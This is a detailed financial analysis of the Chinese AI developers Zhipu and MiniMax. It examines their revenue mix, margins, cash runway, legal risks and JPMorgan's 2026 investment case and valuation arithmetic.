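Even on the adjusted figures, Zhipu lost about 9.20 yuan for every yuan of revenue and MiniMax about $3.50 for every dollar. Other income and gains of $31.2 million, equal to more than half of MiniMax's revenue, also reduced its loss.

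### Zhipu's two margins

On-premise customers bear most of the computing cost after installation, so Zhipu mainly pays the people who install and maintain the model. Cloud customers use computing that Zhipu rents from other companies, and each request adds to Zhipu's costs.

In the first half of 2025 cloud revenue rose 61% to 29.1 million yuan, but the cost of providing the service rose 126% to 29.2 million, making the margin slightly negative. The margin had already fallen from 76% in 2022, when the business was tiny, to 31% in 2023 and 3.4% in 2024. The 2024 price war probably explains some of the fall.

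The on-premise margin also fell, from 68.2% in 2023 to 66.0% in 2024 and then to 59.1%. Computing costs seem to be part of the reason here too. Zhipu spent 35.8 million yuan on computing for customers, which exceeded the entire cost of its cloud business by 6.6 million yuan, so at least that much must have gone into on-premise contracts.

On-premise work brought in 85% of revenue in the first half of 2025 and about the same share in 2024 as a whole, but only 60% in the first half of 2024. The share varies with the timing of a few large contracts. The company's five biggest customers provided 40% of revenue. On-premise customers were no longer all in China, and those in Malaysia and Singapore accounted for 11% of on-premise revenue.

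### MiniMax's three businesses

MiniMax's three main businesses brought in similar amounts in the first nine months of 2025 but had very different customers.

| Business | Revenue | Share of total | Revenue a year earlier | Paying customers | Average spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talkie and Xingye (companion app) | $18.8 million | 35% | $13.5 million | 1,390,400 | $5 |
| Hailuo (video) | $17.5 million | 33% | None | 311,100 | $56 |
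| API and business services | $15.4 million | 29% | $5.9 million | 2,500 | $6,167 |
| Audio and agent apps | $1.8 million | 3% | None | 70,100 | $26 |

Advertising brought in $11.2 million of the companion app's $18.8 million in revenue. The app had about 20 million users a month, but few of them paid, and those who did spent very little. Hailuo, which MiniMax launched in the third quarter of 2024, had far fewer users, who mostly paid for subscriptions. It produced about half of the company's growth.

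About 132,000 developers and businesses had used the API, but only 2,500 had spent the $50 or more that MiniMax required to count them as paying customers. Average spending per paying customer had dropped from $12,454 in all of 2024. MiniMax presented the drop as a sign that smaller customers were joining, which fits the rise in paying customers from 700 to 2,500. The $8,200 average in press summaries of JPMorgan's report is the nine-month figure scaled up to a year.

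Most of MiniMax's revenue came from abroad, and the company attributed its international growth to launching products in many markets at once. A company can do this cheaply with an app that sells subscriptions and advertising, whereas Zhipu had to send people to install its models.

MiniMax's overall gross margin was lower than Zhipu's because it ran almost everything itself, and inference made up more than 90% of its cost of sales. The margin rose from minus 24.7% in 2023 to 12.2% in 2024 and 23.3% in the first nine months of 2025. MiniMax's selling expenses fell from $53.4 million to $39.3 million while its revenue nearly tripled, whereas Zhipu spent more on selling than it earned in revenue.

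### How long the money would last

Zhipu used an average of 327.3 million yuan a month in the first half of 2025. MiniMax expected to average $27.9 million a month over the whole year. It had used $211.3 million by the end of September, so reaching that average would mean using about $41 million a month in the last quarter. The forecast may have been deliberately cautious.

The estimates below divide each company's available funds by these rates, counting from the end of October 2025 for Zhipu and the end of September for MiniMax. The last column also counts the money raised in the listings, before expenses for MiniMax.

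| | Monthly spending | Months without listing money | Months with listing money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhipu, first-half rate | 327.3 million yuan | 27 | 40 |
| MiniMax, expected 2025 average | $27.9 million | 37 | 60 |
| MiniMax, implied last-quarter rate | $41 million | 25 | 40 |

Forty months would take Zhipu to about the start of 2029, the year JPMorgan expected both companies to become profitable. But Zhipu's spending was unlikely to stay level. It had risen from 105.9 million yuan a month in 2023 to 194.5 million in 2024, and by mid-2025 it was more than three times the 2023 rate.

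Only $39.4 million of MiniMax's total was unused bank credit. Zhipu's 8.9 billion yuan also included bank credit, probably a lot of it, since its current assets totaled only 3.7 billion yuan in June. Zhipu would have to repay anything it borrowed. But its monthly spending figure included purchases of investment products, which it could later sell, so its true spending was probably lower.

JPMorgan's forecast that both companies would need outside money in 2026 and 2027 makes sense only if the analysts expected spending to rise well above these rates, or if they counted the January listings towards the 2026 total. It is unclear from the press summaries which explanation is right.

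### Legal and political risks

On 16 January 2025 the US Commerce Department put Zhipu and nine of its subsidiaries on the Entity List, so suppliers need a licence to sell them any goods, software or technology covered by American export rules. Zhipu told investors that it had not relied on such products and expected no serious harm unless the restrictions widened. But it also rents computing power from outside providers and named its dependence on them as a risk, so chip controls could still affect what those providers can offer Zhipu and how much they charge.

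In September 2025 the US government issued another rule, which would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by one on the list. This would presumably cover Zhipu's other subsidiaries. The government postponed the rule until at least October 2026. It is unclear whether the rule then took effect, or whether Zhipu was still on the list in December 2026.

The US government also restricts American investment in Chinese AI companies. Zhipu excluded American investors from its offering. MiniMax told them that they would probably have to notify the US Treasury within 30 days of buying.

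MiniMax's largest legal dispute concerns Hailuo. On 16 September 2025 Disney, Universal, Warner Bros. Discovery and other film companies sued it in a federal court in California. They accused MiniMax of copying their characters directly and of profiting when users did so. They listed about 500 registered films and programmes in their complaint and asked for up to $150,000 per infringed work, a maximum of about $75 million.

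MiniMax denied the claims. It argued that Hailuo only responds to what users type, that many of the registrations cover the same characters, and that courts rarely award the maximum. It called a complete defeat "extremely remote" but conceded elsewhere in the prospectus that the law on AI-generated content was unsettled.

MiniMax could afford $75 million, about 7% of its available funds. A court order restricting Hailuo could do more damage because the product brought in a third of revenue. MiniMax expected any order to cover only particular outputs, such as videos of the studios' characters. It is unclear whether the case had reached a ruling or a settlement by December 2026.

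MiniMax's companion app, Talkie, faces a growing set of American state laws. California, New York, Maine and Utah have passed rules on chatbots that require, among other things, clear notices to users and measures to prevent content that encourages self-harm. California's law, which was due to take effect in January 2026, adds protections for minors and lets individuals sue for damages. MiniMax's lawyers advised that Talkie already complied in the other three states, and the company planned to finish the changes for California by the end of 2025. There is no public confirmation that it did. MiniMax expected the extra cost of changing the app to be small, but Talkie depends on advertising and would also lose revenue if the new notices and safeguards led people to use it less.

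## JPMorgan's argument of 9 February 2026

JPMorgan recommended two companies whose losses were several times their revenue, even though it expected other companies to take most of the profit from AI in China. Xu's team argued that models were becoming alike, that the owners of China's biggest apps would therefore profit most, and that some customers would still prefer to buy from an independent developer. The fullest public summary mixes the analysts' sentences with its writer's own, so the direct quotations are the most reliable record of what the analysts said.

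### Similar models and rising costs

The analysts thought the leading Chinese models were growing more alike in ability, while training and computing power were becoming more expensive. When several models can do a job about equally well, customers choose a supplier for other reasons, such as reliable delivery and whether the company will still exist in a few years. A developer then needs a way to sell its model and enough capital to last until sales cover its costs. According to Wallstreetcn, the analysts also counted model innovation among the factors that would decide the winners, and they put it in the report's title. So they must have thought quality still mattered, but it is hard to see how it could decide much if the models were converging.

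JPMorgan answered this in a report of 27 March, which Deep News' *JPMorgan* (2026) summarises. Customers were starting to use models as agents, which carry out many steps without a person directing each one, and small differences in reliability add up over a long task. If a task has 20 steps that must all succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes 12% of its tasks, while one that is right 95% of the time finishes 36%. If the weaker model costs 1 yuan per attempt and the stronger one 2 yuan, each finished task costs about 8.20 yuan with the weaker model and 5.60 yuan with the stronger one. The stronger model is therefore cheaper to use despite its higher price. This arithmetic assumes that agents never notice and repair their own mistakes. Real agents sometimes do, which would narrow the gap.

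In March the bank still described the leading Chinese models as close in ability, but it now expected capability to determine which companies could charge more, and the gap between strong and weak companies to widen. In February it had stressed distribution and ways of making money, so its emphasis had moved a long way in under seven weeks. Its argument about capital held up better. The bank called the industry a "battle for survival" in which a company that stops improving loses its place, and both Zhipu and MiniMax raised more money in July.

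### Why Tencent and Alibaba would earn the most

The analysts expected lasting profit from generative AI in China to be "highly concentrated in large internet platforms", especially Tencent and Alibaba. Both companies already reach nearly everyone in the country, so they can add AI to an existing app instead of persuading people to download a new one. They can also make money from it through advertising, shopping commissions, games and business services. People use their apps many times a day, which generates enough requests to spread the fixed costs of serving a model.

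Tencent put its chatbot Yuanbao inside WeChat, its messaging and payment app with about 1.4 billion monthly users. Yuanbao appears as a contact, so people can message it as they would a friend. Alibaba connected its Qwen app to its shopping site Taobao, its payment service Alipay, its travel agency Fliggy and its map service Amap. Someone can ask Qwen for a product and pay for it in the same conversation. If fewer shoppers give up before buying, Alibaba collects more in commissions and can charge more for advertising, even if nobody pays for Qwen.

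On this view, a platform can benefit when a rival releases a better and cheaper model. iTiger's *JPMorgan* reports that the bank thought Tencent would probably gain the most of any internet platform if DeepSeek's next version made inference much cheaper. Tencent could then afford to build AI into the apps people use all day. According to Longport, the bank argued in a March report on Tencent that AI inside existing workflows mattered more than a chatbot's download ranking.

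But there was little proof that the platforms could turn this reach into profit. Shen and Ao reported in *China's tech giants set to lead AI growth in 2026* that JPMorgan's analysts had already expected Tencent and Alibaba to lead AI adoption in 2026, despite the absence of "clear evidence" that AI features made money. In May, Alibaba announced its first operating loss since 2021, which was partly due to its AI spending, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba, Tencent Investors Look Past Slow Growth to AI Potential* (2026). A company building a new business can be expected to lose money early on, so the loss doesn't refute a forecast about lasting profit. The source of Alibaba's AI revenue fits the argument less well. The company expected annual recurring revenue from its models and AI services to reach 10 billion yuan in June, so it was earning at least some of its AI money by selling AI directly,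 as the independents do.

The choice of Tencent and Alibaba also leaves out ByteDance, which has a huge audience, an advertising business and the Doubao chatbot. On 30 January, ten days before the Zhipu and MiniMax report, the bank put Doubao's audience at about 100 million people a day, according to Long (2026), in *China AI Trading*. The bank also warned that it was too early to pick winners among Chinese chatbots, because early market share would not protect a company for long. It recommended companies that would benefit whichever chatbot won, such as Alibaba and Baidu for computing and Kuaishou for advertising. ByteDance meets all three conditions that the bank applied to Tencent and Alibaba, but it is a private company, so JPMorgan had no shares to rate. This may explain why it received less attention.

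JPMorgan published a fuller profit forecast on 24 September, which the Chinese financial news service 格隆汇 covered in *小摩重点推荐三家中国AI股* (2026). The bank expected Chinese AI companies of all kinds to make $544 billion in operating profit from 2026 to 2030, with the yearly figure rising from $27 billion to $243 billion. Models and applications would account for a third of the total and nearly two-thirds of the growth, and hardware and cloud computing for the rest. The models and applications category includes those of Tencent and Alibaba, so the forecast doesn't show how much the independent companies would earn.

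JPMorgan's later views weaken the part of its February argument that rests on WeChat and Taobao. The bank now expected businesses to use 69% of all tokens in 2030, and in June it had seen no near-term way to make money from consumer AI. Alibaba and Tencent were still among its three favourite shares, along with Zhipu. But the bank did not mention shopping among its reasons for choosing Alibaba. Its main reason was now that the company makes its own chips, runs its own cloud and trains its own models.

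### Recommending two independents anyway

The profit claim covers only China, and MiniMax earned most of its revenue elsewhere. A small company also doesn't need most of the profit to be a good investment. Its shares would do well if it earned more than investors had priced in, even if Tencent earned 20 times as much. One per cent of the $243 billion forecast for 2030 would be $2.4 billion, while Zhipu's revenue in 2025 was about $100 million.

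The bank argued that independents have an advantage it called "structural neutrality". An independent earns money when customers use its model, and it has no large business that competes with theirs. For example, Zhipu owns no shops, but an online retailer that buys a shopping assistant from Alibaba depends on the owner of Taobao. The retailer may worry that Alibaba will learn about its customers or raise the price later. JPMorgan added that independents sell their models "without requiring customers to bind to a single infrastructure or software ecosystem".

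This is plausible, but the press summaries mention no survey, customer or contract that supports it. The best evidence comes from Zhipu, which reported in Knowledge Atlas' *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025* that nine of China's ten largest internet companies had integrated its GLM models. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had integrated GLM-5 within 24 hours of its release. Some of the nine presumably compete with Alibaba or Tencent and would rather not buy from them. But GLM-5 is an open model, and "integrated" could mean that a platform hosts it for its own cloud customers without paying Zhipu much. Zhipu didn't disclose what the nine companies paid.

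MiniMax is a weaker example of neutrality because it competes with some of its own customers. A company that uses MiniMax's API to build a video tool or a companion app competes with Hailuo or Talkie, which together brought in 68% of MiniMax's revenue in the first nine months of 2025.

MiniMax also has close ties to Alibaba. In August 2026 Alibaba held about 11.36% of the company, according to MiniMax's *Revision of Annual Caps for Continuing Connected Transactions* (2026). In the first half of 2026 MiniMax paid Alibaba's cloud division $75.6 million, as much as in all of 2025, while Alibaba paid MiniMax only $0.5 million for its API. The cloud bill equaled nearly a fifth of MiniMax's combined cost of sales and research spending. If the retailer in the example chose MiniMax to avoid Alibaba's model, some of its money might still reach Alibaba, and MiniMax would depend on Alibaba for computing.

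MiniMax expected both sides of the relationship to grow. It asked its other shareholders to approve much higher limits on the yearly payments.

| Yearly limit | 2026, old | 2026, new | 2028, old | 2028, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax pays Alibaba for cloud services | $115 million | $300 million | $135 million | $500 million |
| Alibaba pays MiniMax for its API | $0.65 million | $7.5 million | $1.5 million | $33 million |

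These are upper limits, not orders. Still, a limit of $33 million suggests that Alibaba might become a serious customer, even though it has strong models of its own. If it does buy that much, it will be for what MiniMax's models can do, especially with speech and audio, since Alibaba doesn't need a supplier that is neutral towards Alibaba.

Platforms can also offer much of what neutrality is supposed to provide. Their clouds host other developers' models, and Alibaba publishes the weights of many Qwen models. The retailer could run one of these on its own machines without Alibaba seeing any of its data.

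Even with open weights, customers still depend partly on the developer. In July JPMorgan noted that a published model doesn't change, while the developer keeps improving the version behind its own API, according to a Chinese news summary (许, *摩根大通：开源潮下中国AI进入"赢家多吃"时代，上调智谱目标价至2000港元*). The bank also estimated that a month's typical work on DeepSeek's V4 Pro model cost $24 to $41 through DeepSeek and $85 to $196 through some other hosts, partly because DeepSeek could reuse more of its earlier computation. A customer that wants the newest version at the lowest price therefore still has to deal with the developer, and may care who that is.

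By March, JPMorgan thought the advantage of "cloud neutrality" was weakening. Alibaba had made business AI a priority, Tencent was selling agents to companies, and the independents were increasingly selling the same thing through their APIs. Neutrality may get an independent onto a customer's shortlist, but there is little sign that it has won many sales. Demand for coding and agents is a simpler explanation for the two companies' growth since February.

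### The case for Zhipu

JPMorgan saw Zhipu's on-premise business as a stable base. A bank or ministry that installs GLM has to connect it to its own systems, and would have to redo much of that work to change supplier. When Zhipu releases a better model, the customer can pay for an upgrade, so one-off sales would gradually come to resemble a subscription. JPMorgan expected growth to come from the API, as programmers around the world adopted GLM-4.7, then Zhipu's newest model. The analysts chose coding because programmers use models heavily and are willing to pay for good ones.

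Customers can also switch to another company's model instead of upgrading. Much of the work of connecting a model to their internal systems would carry over, and 01.AI was already adapting DeepSeek's free models for business clients.

Zhipu's later accounts support the growth argument much better than the anchor argument. The figures come from its annual results and from the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), which Zhipu published under its new name, Z.AI. Figures for the second half of 2025 are the full-year figures minus those for the first half.

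| | First half of 2025 | Second half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-premise revenue | 161.8 million yuan | 372.2 million yuan | 128.7 million yuan |
| On-premise gross margin | 59.1% | 44.4% | 37.9% |
| Cloud revenue | 29.1 million yuan | 161.3 million yuan | 825.2 million yuan |
| Cloud gross margin | -0.4% | 22.4% | 24.6% |

The analysts expected Zhipu's cloud revenue and margins to rise from the second half of 2025, and both did. That half-year had already ended when they wrote, but Zhipu hadn't yet published its results. By the first half of 2026, the cloud business produced about four-fifths of gross profit.

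Zhipu's on-premise revenue fell by a fifth from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, and gross profit from it halved. Zhipu said it had become more selective about this work and that some customers had moved to its API, but it did not say how many. It had an obvious reason to describe the fall as a choice. If many customers did move, JPMorgan was right that they would keep paying Zhipu, although for a product with a lower margin.

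The growth also depends heavily on coding, which Zhipu called its main source of revenue. Its trials in law, finance and education had not brought in significant money by August, and cybersecurity was the furthest along. According to 智通财经's *小摩：仍看好中国AI模型板块 将智谱(02513)列为板块首选* (2026), a Chinese news report, JPMorgan acknowledged on 4 November that demand beyond coding was arriving later than it had expected, but still ranked Zhipu first among Chinese model developers.

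### The case for MiniMax

Foreign revenue was central to the case for MiniMax. The analysts thought price competition in China was fierce and inference was expensive, so a company that could sell abroad would have more varied income and better margins. According to Deep News, Xu's team also saw foreign sales as proof of "genuine competitiveness".

MiniMax's foreign revenue more than tripled, from $21.9 million in the first half of 2025 to $70.8 million in the first half of 2026, according to MiniMax's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026). But its revenue in mainland China grew more than fivefold, so the foreign share of revenue fell from 71.8% to 60.8%. Gross margin rose from 12.1% to 17.9% over the same period, which MiniMax attributed to more efficient infrastructure. A shift towards foreign customers can't explain the increase, because the foreign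 share fell.

The bank also liked the even split between the companion app, video and the API, because a weak year in one business would do less damage. But the API and other business services later grew from 30.3% of revenue to 63.4%, which made MiniMax look more like Zhipu. According to another Chinese summary, 董's *摩根大通：GLM-5.3升级+DeepSeek提价重塑中国AI，上调智谱与MiniMax目标价*, the bank doubted in August that an independent company could make much money from video against ByteDance and Kuaishou, which own the apps where people watch it. Here the bank applied its earlier profit-pool argument to one of its own recommendations.

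For the companion app, JPMorgan forecast that 18% of users would pay by 2030, a rate it took from the streaming company Tencent Music, and that average revenue would be $31 a year. If the $31 is per paying user, the app would earn about $5.60 a year per monthly user, excluding advertising. In 2025 it earned about $0.50. An elevenfold increase is a lot to expect from people who mostly chat with AI characters for free, and the share of users who pay for music may not predict how many of them will pay.

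MiniMax released a new model about every two months, compared with an industry average of three to four months. Zhipu kept a similar pace, releasing six versions of GLM in about 11 months.

Last, JPMorgan argued that MiniMax benefits from user feedback. Millions of people talk to Talkie's characters every day, and MiniMax uses what it learns from them to adjust its models. Better models should attract more users, who provide more feedback. In *Agent驱动全球模型厂MaaS收入爆发，国产模型各有优势*, 张 and 陈 (2026), two analysts at the Chinese brokerage Guosen Securities, think this effect is weak in AI because feedback from people is less valuable than results a machine can check. In coding, for example, a computer can check thousands of times an hour whether a program runs, without asking anyone. Talkie's conversations probably help MiniMax improve Talkie, but they are unlikely to make a model much better at fixing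 software.

### From training to inference

Both cases rely on a forecast of computing costs. JPMorgan expected training to fall from 93% of Zhipu's computing costs in 2025 to 32% in 2030, and from 80% to 28% at MiniMax. Inference would make up the rest. The analysts reasoned that developers would become more selective about very large training runs once the basic designs had settled, while customers' use of the models kept growing.

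This would move much of the computing bill from research spending into cost of sales. For example, a developer might have revenue of 120 million yuan and computing costs of 100 million yuan, with those costs divided between the two categories in the proportions forecast for Zhipu. The example leaves out all other costs and keeps revenue and total computing costs the same, so only the division changes.

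| Million yuan | 2025 division | 2030 division |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 120 | 120 |
| Inference, in cost of sales | 7 | 68 |
| Gross profit | 113 | 52 |
| Gross margin | 94% | 43% |
| Training, in research spending | 93 | 32 |
| Left after all computing | 20 | 20 |
| Gross margin if inference becomes 25% cheaper | 96% | 57.5% |
| Left after all computing in that case | 21.75 | 37 |

The developer makes the same 20 million yuan under both divisions, but its gross margin falls by more than half as costs move into cost of sales. Making inference a quarter cheaper hardly matters under the 2025 division, but under the 2030 division it adds 14 percentage points to the margin and nearly doubles the profit. This is why the bank put so much weight on API prices, inference efficiency and how fully a developer uses its chips.

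A developer can spend more on training even as training's share of its computing costs falls. If Zhipu's total computing costs grew to 2.9 times their 2025 level, training could fall to 32% of the total while spending on it stayed the same in yuan. If the total grew tenfold, a 32% share would be more than triple the 2025 spending on training. The percentages don't support the description of the forecast in Wallstreetcn's summary as the end of an arms race.

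Some of the predicted shift has already happened. Between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, Zhipu's cost of sales rose from 95.5 million yuan to 702.3 million, mainly because of computing, and its gross margin fell from 50.0% to 26.4%. Cost of sales rose from 6% to 33% of research spending. But research spending also grew by a third, to 2,131 million yuan.

Cheaper inference has been slow to raise Zhipu's margin. Zhipu reported in August that its inference cost per token had fallen by 80% since the start of the year and that its average API price had doubled. Together, those changes should have pushed its cloud margin far above 24.6%. Much of the saving may have come too late to affect that figure, since Zhipu first ran a very large service entirely on Chinese chips with a model it released in August. Coding subscribers also pay a fixed fee, so Zhipu's margin on them falls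 when they use more tokens.

In March, JPMorgan raised the main objection to its own forecast. Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $14 billion by February 2026, yet the company was still raising $30 billion, largely to keep developing frontier models. If a company with that much revenue can't cut back on model development, Zhipu and MiniMax may never be able to either. A developer that trains less may soon have a weaker model, and JPMorgan itself believed that developers with weaker models lose the ability to charge high prices.

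Neither company planned to slow model development in 2026. Zhipu was training a larger base model and titled a section of its interim results "Scaling Never Stops". MiniMax's research spending rose by 138.8% in the first half of the year, mainly because of training. It planned to put about $1.6 billion from its July fundraising into infrastructure and model research by the end of 2027. That would add about $93 million a month to its research spending, which had averaged $49 million a month.

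A company with high training costs can still become profitable if its gross profit grows faster than its research spending, which was the test JPMorgan proposed in March. In the first half of 2026, both companies passed it in percentage terms. Zhipu's gross profit grew by 164% and its research spending by 34%, while MiniMax's gross profit grew by 465% and its research spending by 139%. But the gap in yuan between research spending and gross profit widened at both companies, because research spending started from a much higher level. Zhipu's gross profit rose by 156 million yuan, while its research spending rose by 537 million.

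If these growth rates continued, gross profit would overtake research spending at both companies around 2029, the year JPMorgan expected them to become profitable. But Zhipu's gross profit would have to grow about 20-fold by then and MiniMax's about 200-fold, and neither company would yet have covered its selling and administrative costs.

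## The price targets and the $1.4 trillion market forecast

JPMorgan expected neither company to make a profit before 2029, so Xu's team had no near-term earnings on which to value the shares. Its price targets therefore depended heavily on forecasts for the two companies in 2030. Wallstreetcn gives the main forecasts from the February report.

| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue growth, 2026 to 2030 | 127% | 138% |
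| First profitable year | 2029 | 2029 |
| Adjusted net margin in 2030 | 20% | 24% |
| Outside funding needed in 2026 and again in 2027 | 5 billion yuan | $700 million |
| Price target | HK$400 | HK$700 |

Over four years, these growth rates would multiply Zhipu's revenue by about 27 and MiniMax's by about 32.

The press summaries omit the 2026 revenue figures that this growth starts from, but other forecasters published theirs. The Chinese brokerage GF Securities expected 1.53 billion yuan for Zhipu. Jain (2026), writing for S&P Global in April, reported an analyst consensus of $219 million for MiniMax. If revenue grew from those figures at JPMorgan's rates, Zhipu would take in about 41 billion yuan in 2030 and MiniMax about $7 billion, compared with 724 million yuan and $79 million in 2025.

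If the growth rates cover 2025–2030 instead, as Stock News reports, the extra year matters less than it seems because growth starts from lower revenue. Five years of growth from the 2025 figures would bring 2030 revenue to about 44 billion yuan for Zhipu and $6 billion for MiniMax. The MiniMax figure is close to the 2030 consensus of $5.8 billion that Jain reported, so Stock News may have the right period.

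The margins would be as hard to achieve as the growth. Zhipu's gross margin was 26.4% in the first half of 2026. At that level, a 20% net margin would leave 6.4% of revenue for research, sales, administration and tax, so the bank must have expected the gross margin to rise a lot. The net margins are also "adjusted", so if JPMorgan left out the same costs as the companies do, profit under ordinary accounting rules would be lower.

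### Working backwards from the targets

The clearest description of the bank's method comes from August 2026, when Wallstreetcn reported that the analysts multiplied each company's expected 2030 earnings per share by 20 and discounted the result to December 2026 at 15% a year.

The 20 is a price-earnings ratio, the share price divided by a year's earnings per share. The analysts were assuming that in 2030 investors would pay HK$20 for every HK$1 of yearly earnings. Discounting converts that future price into an earlier one. An investor who wants a return of 15% a year will pay about HK$57 in December 2026 for something worth HK$100 four years later, because HK$57 growing at 15% a year becomes HK$100. As a formula:

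Price target = 2030 earnings per share × 20 ÷ 1.15⁴

JPMorgan's earnings forecasts are not public, but anyone can run the formula backwards to find the earnings that each target requires.

| Target | 2030 earnings per share required |
|---|---|
| Zhipu, February: HK$400 | HK$35 |
| MiniMax, February: HK$700 | HK$61 |
| Zhipu, August: HK$1,800 | HK$157 |
| MiniMax, August: HK$260 | HK$23 |

This calculation discounts over four years, from December 2030 back to December 2026. But analysts often apply a price-earnings ratio to the coming year's earnings. The HK$20 price would then be for December 2029, leaving only three years to discount, and the HK$400 target would require HK$30 a share.

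Zhipu had 488 million shares at the end of November, according to a monthly filing, Z.AI's *智谱:股份发行人证券变动的月报表2026年11月* (2026). The August target requires a 2030 profit of HK$157 a share, or about HK$77 billion ($9.8 billion) in total. At the 20% net margin JPMorgan forecast in February, Zhipu would need revenue of about 330 billion yuan to earn that much. That is 38% of the 879 billion yuan that Goldman Sachs estimated in July for total Chinese model revenue in 2030. JPMorgan may have raised its margin forecast by August, or expected a bigger market than Goldman did.

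The number of shares could also grow, because Zhipu has issued convertible bonds, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. Full conversion at HK$892.50 a share would create another 26.4 million shares. The same HK$77 billion would then come to HK$149 a share, and the target would fall by about HK$90, unless the analysts had already counted the new shares.

### Which multiple the bank used in February

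The February targets probably came from a similar calculation with a higher multiple. China Daily called HK$400 a "year-end" target, so the date matches. An online summary of JPMorgan's *MiniMax (100.HK): What has changed since the M3 release on June 1?* (2026) gives the same 15% discount rate.

On 22 June, JPMorgan's analysts based a HK$1,800 target for Zhipu on 30 times 2030 earnings, according to 智通财经's *小摩：重申智谱(02513)“增持”评级 目标价上调至1800港元* (2026). By August, after two changes, the target was back at HK$1,800, but at 20 times earnings. That target requires 2030 earnings of HK$105 a share at 30 times and HK$157 at 20 times. The analysts had apparently raised their earnings forecast by half and cut the multiple by a third, which left the target the same.

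The public summaries don't give February's multiple, but the other February forecasts allow a rough test. The table below applies JPMorgan's growth rates and net margins to the 2026 revenue forecasts from GF Securities and Jain. It uses 446 million shares for Zhipu, which matches the March market value on Google Finance's *Knowledge Atlas Technology JSC Ltd*, and 322 million for MiniMax, which matches Goldman's February valuation.

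| | Zhipu | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue in 2026 | 1.53 billion yuan | $219 million |
| Revenue in 2030 | 40.6 billion yuan | $7.0 billion |
| Net profit in 2030 | 8.1 billion yuan | $1.7 billion |
| Earnings per share in 2030 | HK$20 | HK$41 |
| Value in December 2026 at 20 times earnings | HK$233 | HK$467 |
| Value in December 2026 at 30 times earnings | HK$350 | HK$700 |
| JPMorgan's February target | HK$400 | HK$700 |

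A multiple of 20 falls well short for both companies, while 30 comes close for Zhipu and matches the consensus for MiniMax. The exact match is partly luck, since the MiniMax consensus dates from two months after the report. JPMorgan could also have used 20 and expected much higher 2026 revenue than other analysts. But 30 is more likely, and with that multiple the February targets required 2030 earnings of only HK$23 a share at Zhipu and HK$41 at MiniMax.

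In August the bank justified its multiple of 20, which was higher than for China's leading internet companies, by pointing to revenue growth of more than 100% a year from 2026 to 2030. This is an odd reason, because somebody who buys the shares at the end of 2030 has missed that growth and should pay extra only for later growth. A company that has doubled its revenue every year will probably keep growing quickly for a while, so a premium could be reasonable, but the press summaries give no forecast beyond 2030.

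### How much the HK$400 target moves

Small changes to the assumptions make a large difference to the target over four years. Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the others fixed. The results don't depend on the multiple the bank started from, because each change raises or lowers the target in proportion.

| Assumption | Zhipu target |
|---|---|
| As published | HK$400 |
| Revenue grows 100% a year instead of 127% | HK$241 |
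| Discount rate of 20% instead of 15% | HK$337 |
| Both of these | HK$203 |
| Net margin of 10% instead of 20% | HK$200 |
| Zhipu reaches its 2030 earnings a year late | HK$348 |

Assuming growth of 100% a year lowers the target by 40%, even though revenue would still increase 16-fold. The discount rate matters less, but nobody can observe the right rate for a company like Zhipu, and an analyst could defend 20% as easily as 15%.

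The method also leaves out the losses Zhipu would make before 2029, except where they force it to issue shares or borrow. If Zhipu raised the forecast 10 billion yuan by selling shares at HK$400, it would issue about 28 million, and each existing share would be worth about 6% less. It is unclear whether Xu's team had already allowed for this dilution.

GF Securities valued Zhipu on expected 2026 sales rather than 2030 forecasts. It chose a multiple of 70, or about HK$270 a share, after looking at how investors valued MiniMax and SenseTime. This requires less guessing about the distant future, but if investors were overpaying for MiniMax, GF would have overvalued Zhipu too. JPMorgan's targets looked no cheaper by this measure. In June they equalled 57 times expected 2027 sales for Zhipu and 29 times for MiniMax, according to 卜's *谁降价谁更弱势！摩根大通：智谱和Minimax做了同样的实验，但结果相反*.

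### What the $1.4 trillion counts

JPMorgan presented MiniMax as a way to invest in a global AI market worth $1.4 trillion by 2030. Deep News mentions the figure twice, first without naming a forecaster and then in a sentence it attributes to the bank. The number could be JPMorgan's own estimate or a research firm's. The article gives no base year and does not define the market, so it is unclear whether the total includes chips, services or the extra advertising that AI helps companies sell.

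Other forecasts give some idea of what such a large number would have to include. Two come from sales pages for market-research reports titled *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, one of them by Global Industry Analysts. JPMorgan had also estimated OpenAI's addressable market, meaning all the spending it could compete for, according to Lichtenberg's *OpenAI faces an 'increasingly fragile moat,' JPMorgan says* (2025). Pandaily's *MiniMax Launches IPO, Set to List on HKEX on January 9* cites UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development agency, and Space Daily cites the consultancy Frost & Sullivan.

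| Forecast | What it covers | Size in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| UNCTAD, in Pandaily | Global AI market | About $1.8 trillion, on a steady path to $4.8 trillion in 2033 |
| JPMorgan, February 2026 | Global AI market, undefined | $1.4 trillion |
| *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* | AI software, hardware and other segments | $1.3 trillion |
| JPMorgan, July 2025, in Lichtenberg | OpenAI's addressable market | $700 billion or more |
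| Global Industry Analysts | AI software, hardware and other segments | $531 billion |
| MiniMax's draft prospectus | Foundation models worldwide | More than $300 billion |
| Goldman Sachs, July 2026 | Chinese model revenue | 879 billion yuan (about $131 billion) |
| Frost & Sullivan, in Space Daily | Large language models in China | 101 billion yuan ($14.5 billion) |

JPMorgan's $1.4 trillion forecast is more than four times the minimum market size that MiniMax's prospectus gives for foundation models, the general-purpose models that Zhipu and MiniMax sell. It is also close to a forecast that includes hardware, so it probably covers much that neither company sells.

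The two market-research reports both expect growth of about 29% a year from 2024, but one starts from a market of $270.5 billion and the other from $115.1 billion, so the first arrives at a total almost two and a half times as large. The $1.4 trillion forecast for 2030 gives no base year, so readers can't check what starting point it uses.

The forecasts for China are further apart. Goldman's figure is nearly nine times Frost & Sullivan's, partly because Goldman made its estimate half a year later, after spending on coding models had surged. The 41 billion yuan in revenue that JPMorgan forecast for Zhipu in February would be less than 5% of the market Goldman expected but 40% of the market Frost & Sullivan expected, which seems implausible with Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent competing. Both shares would be lower if the market forecasts cover only sales inside China, because some of Zhipu's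 revenue comes from abroad.

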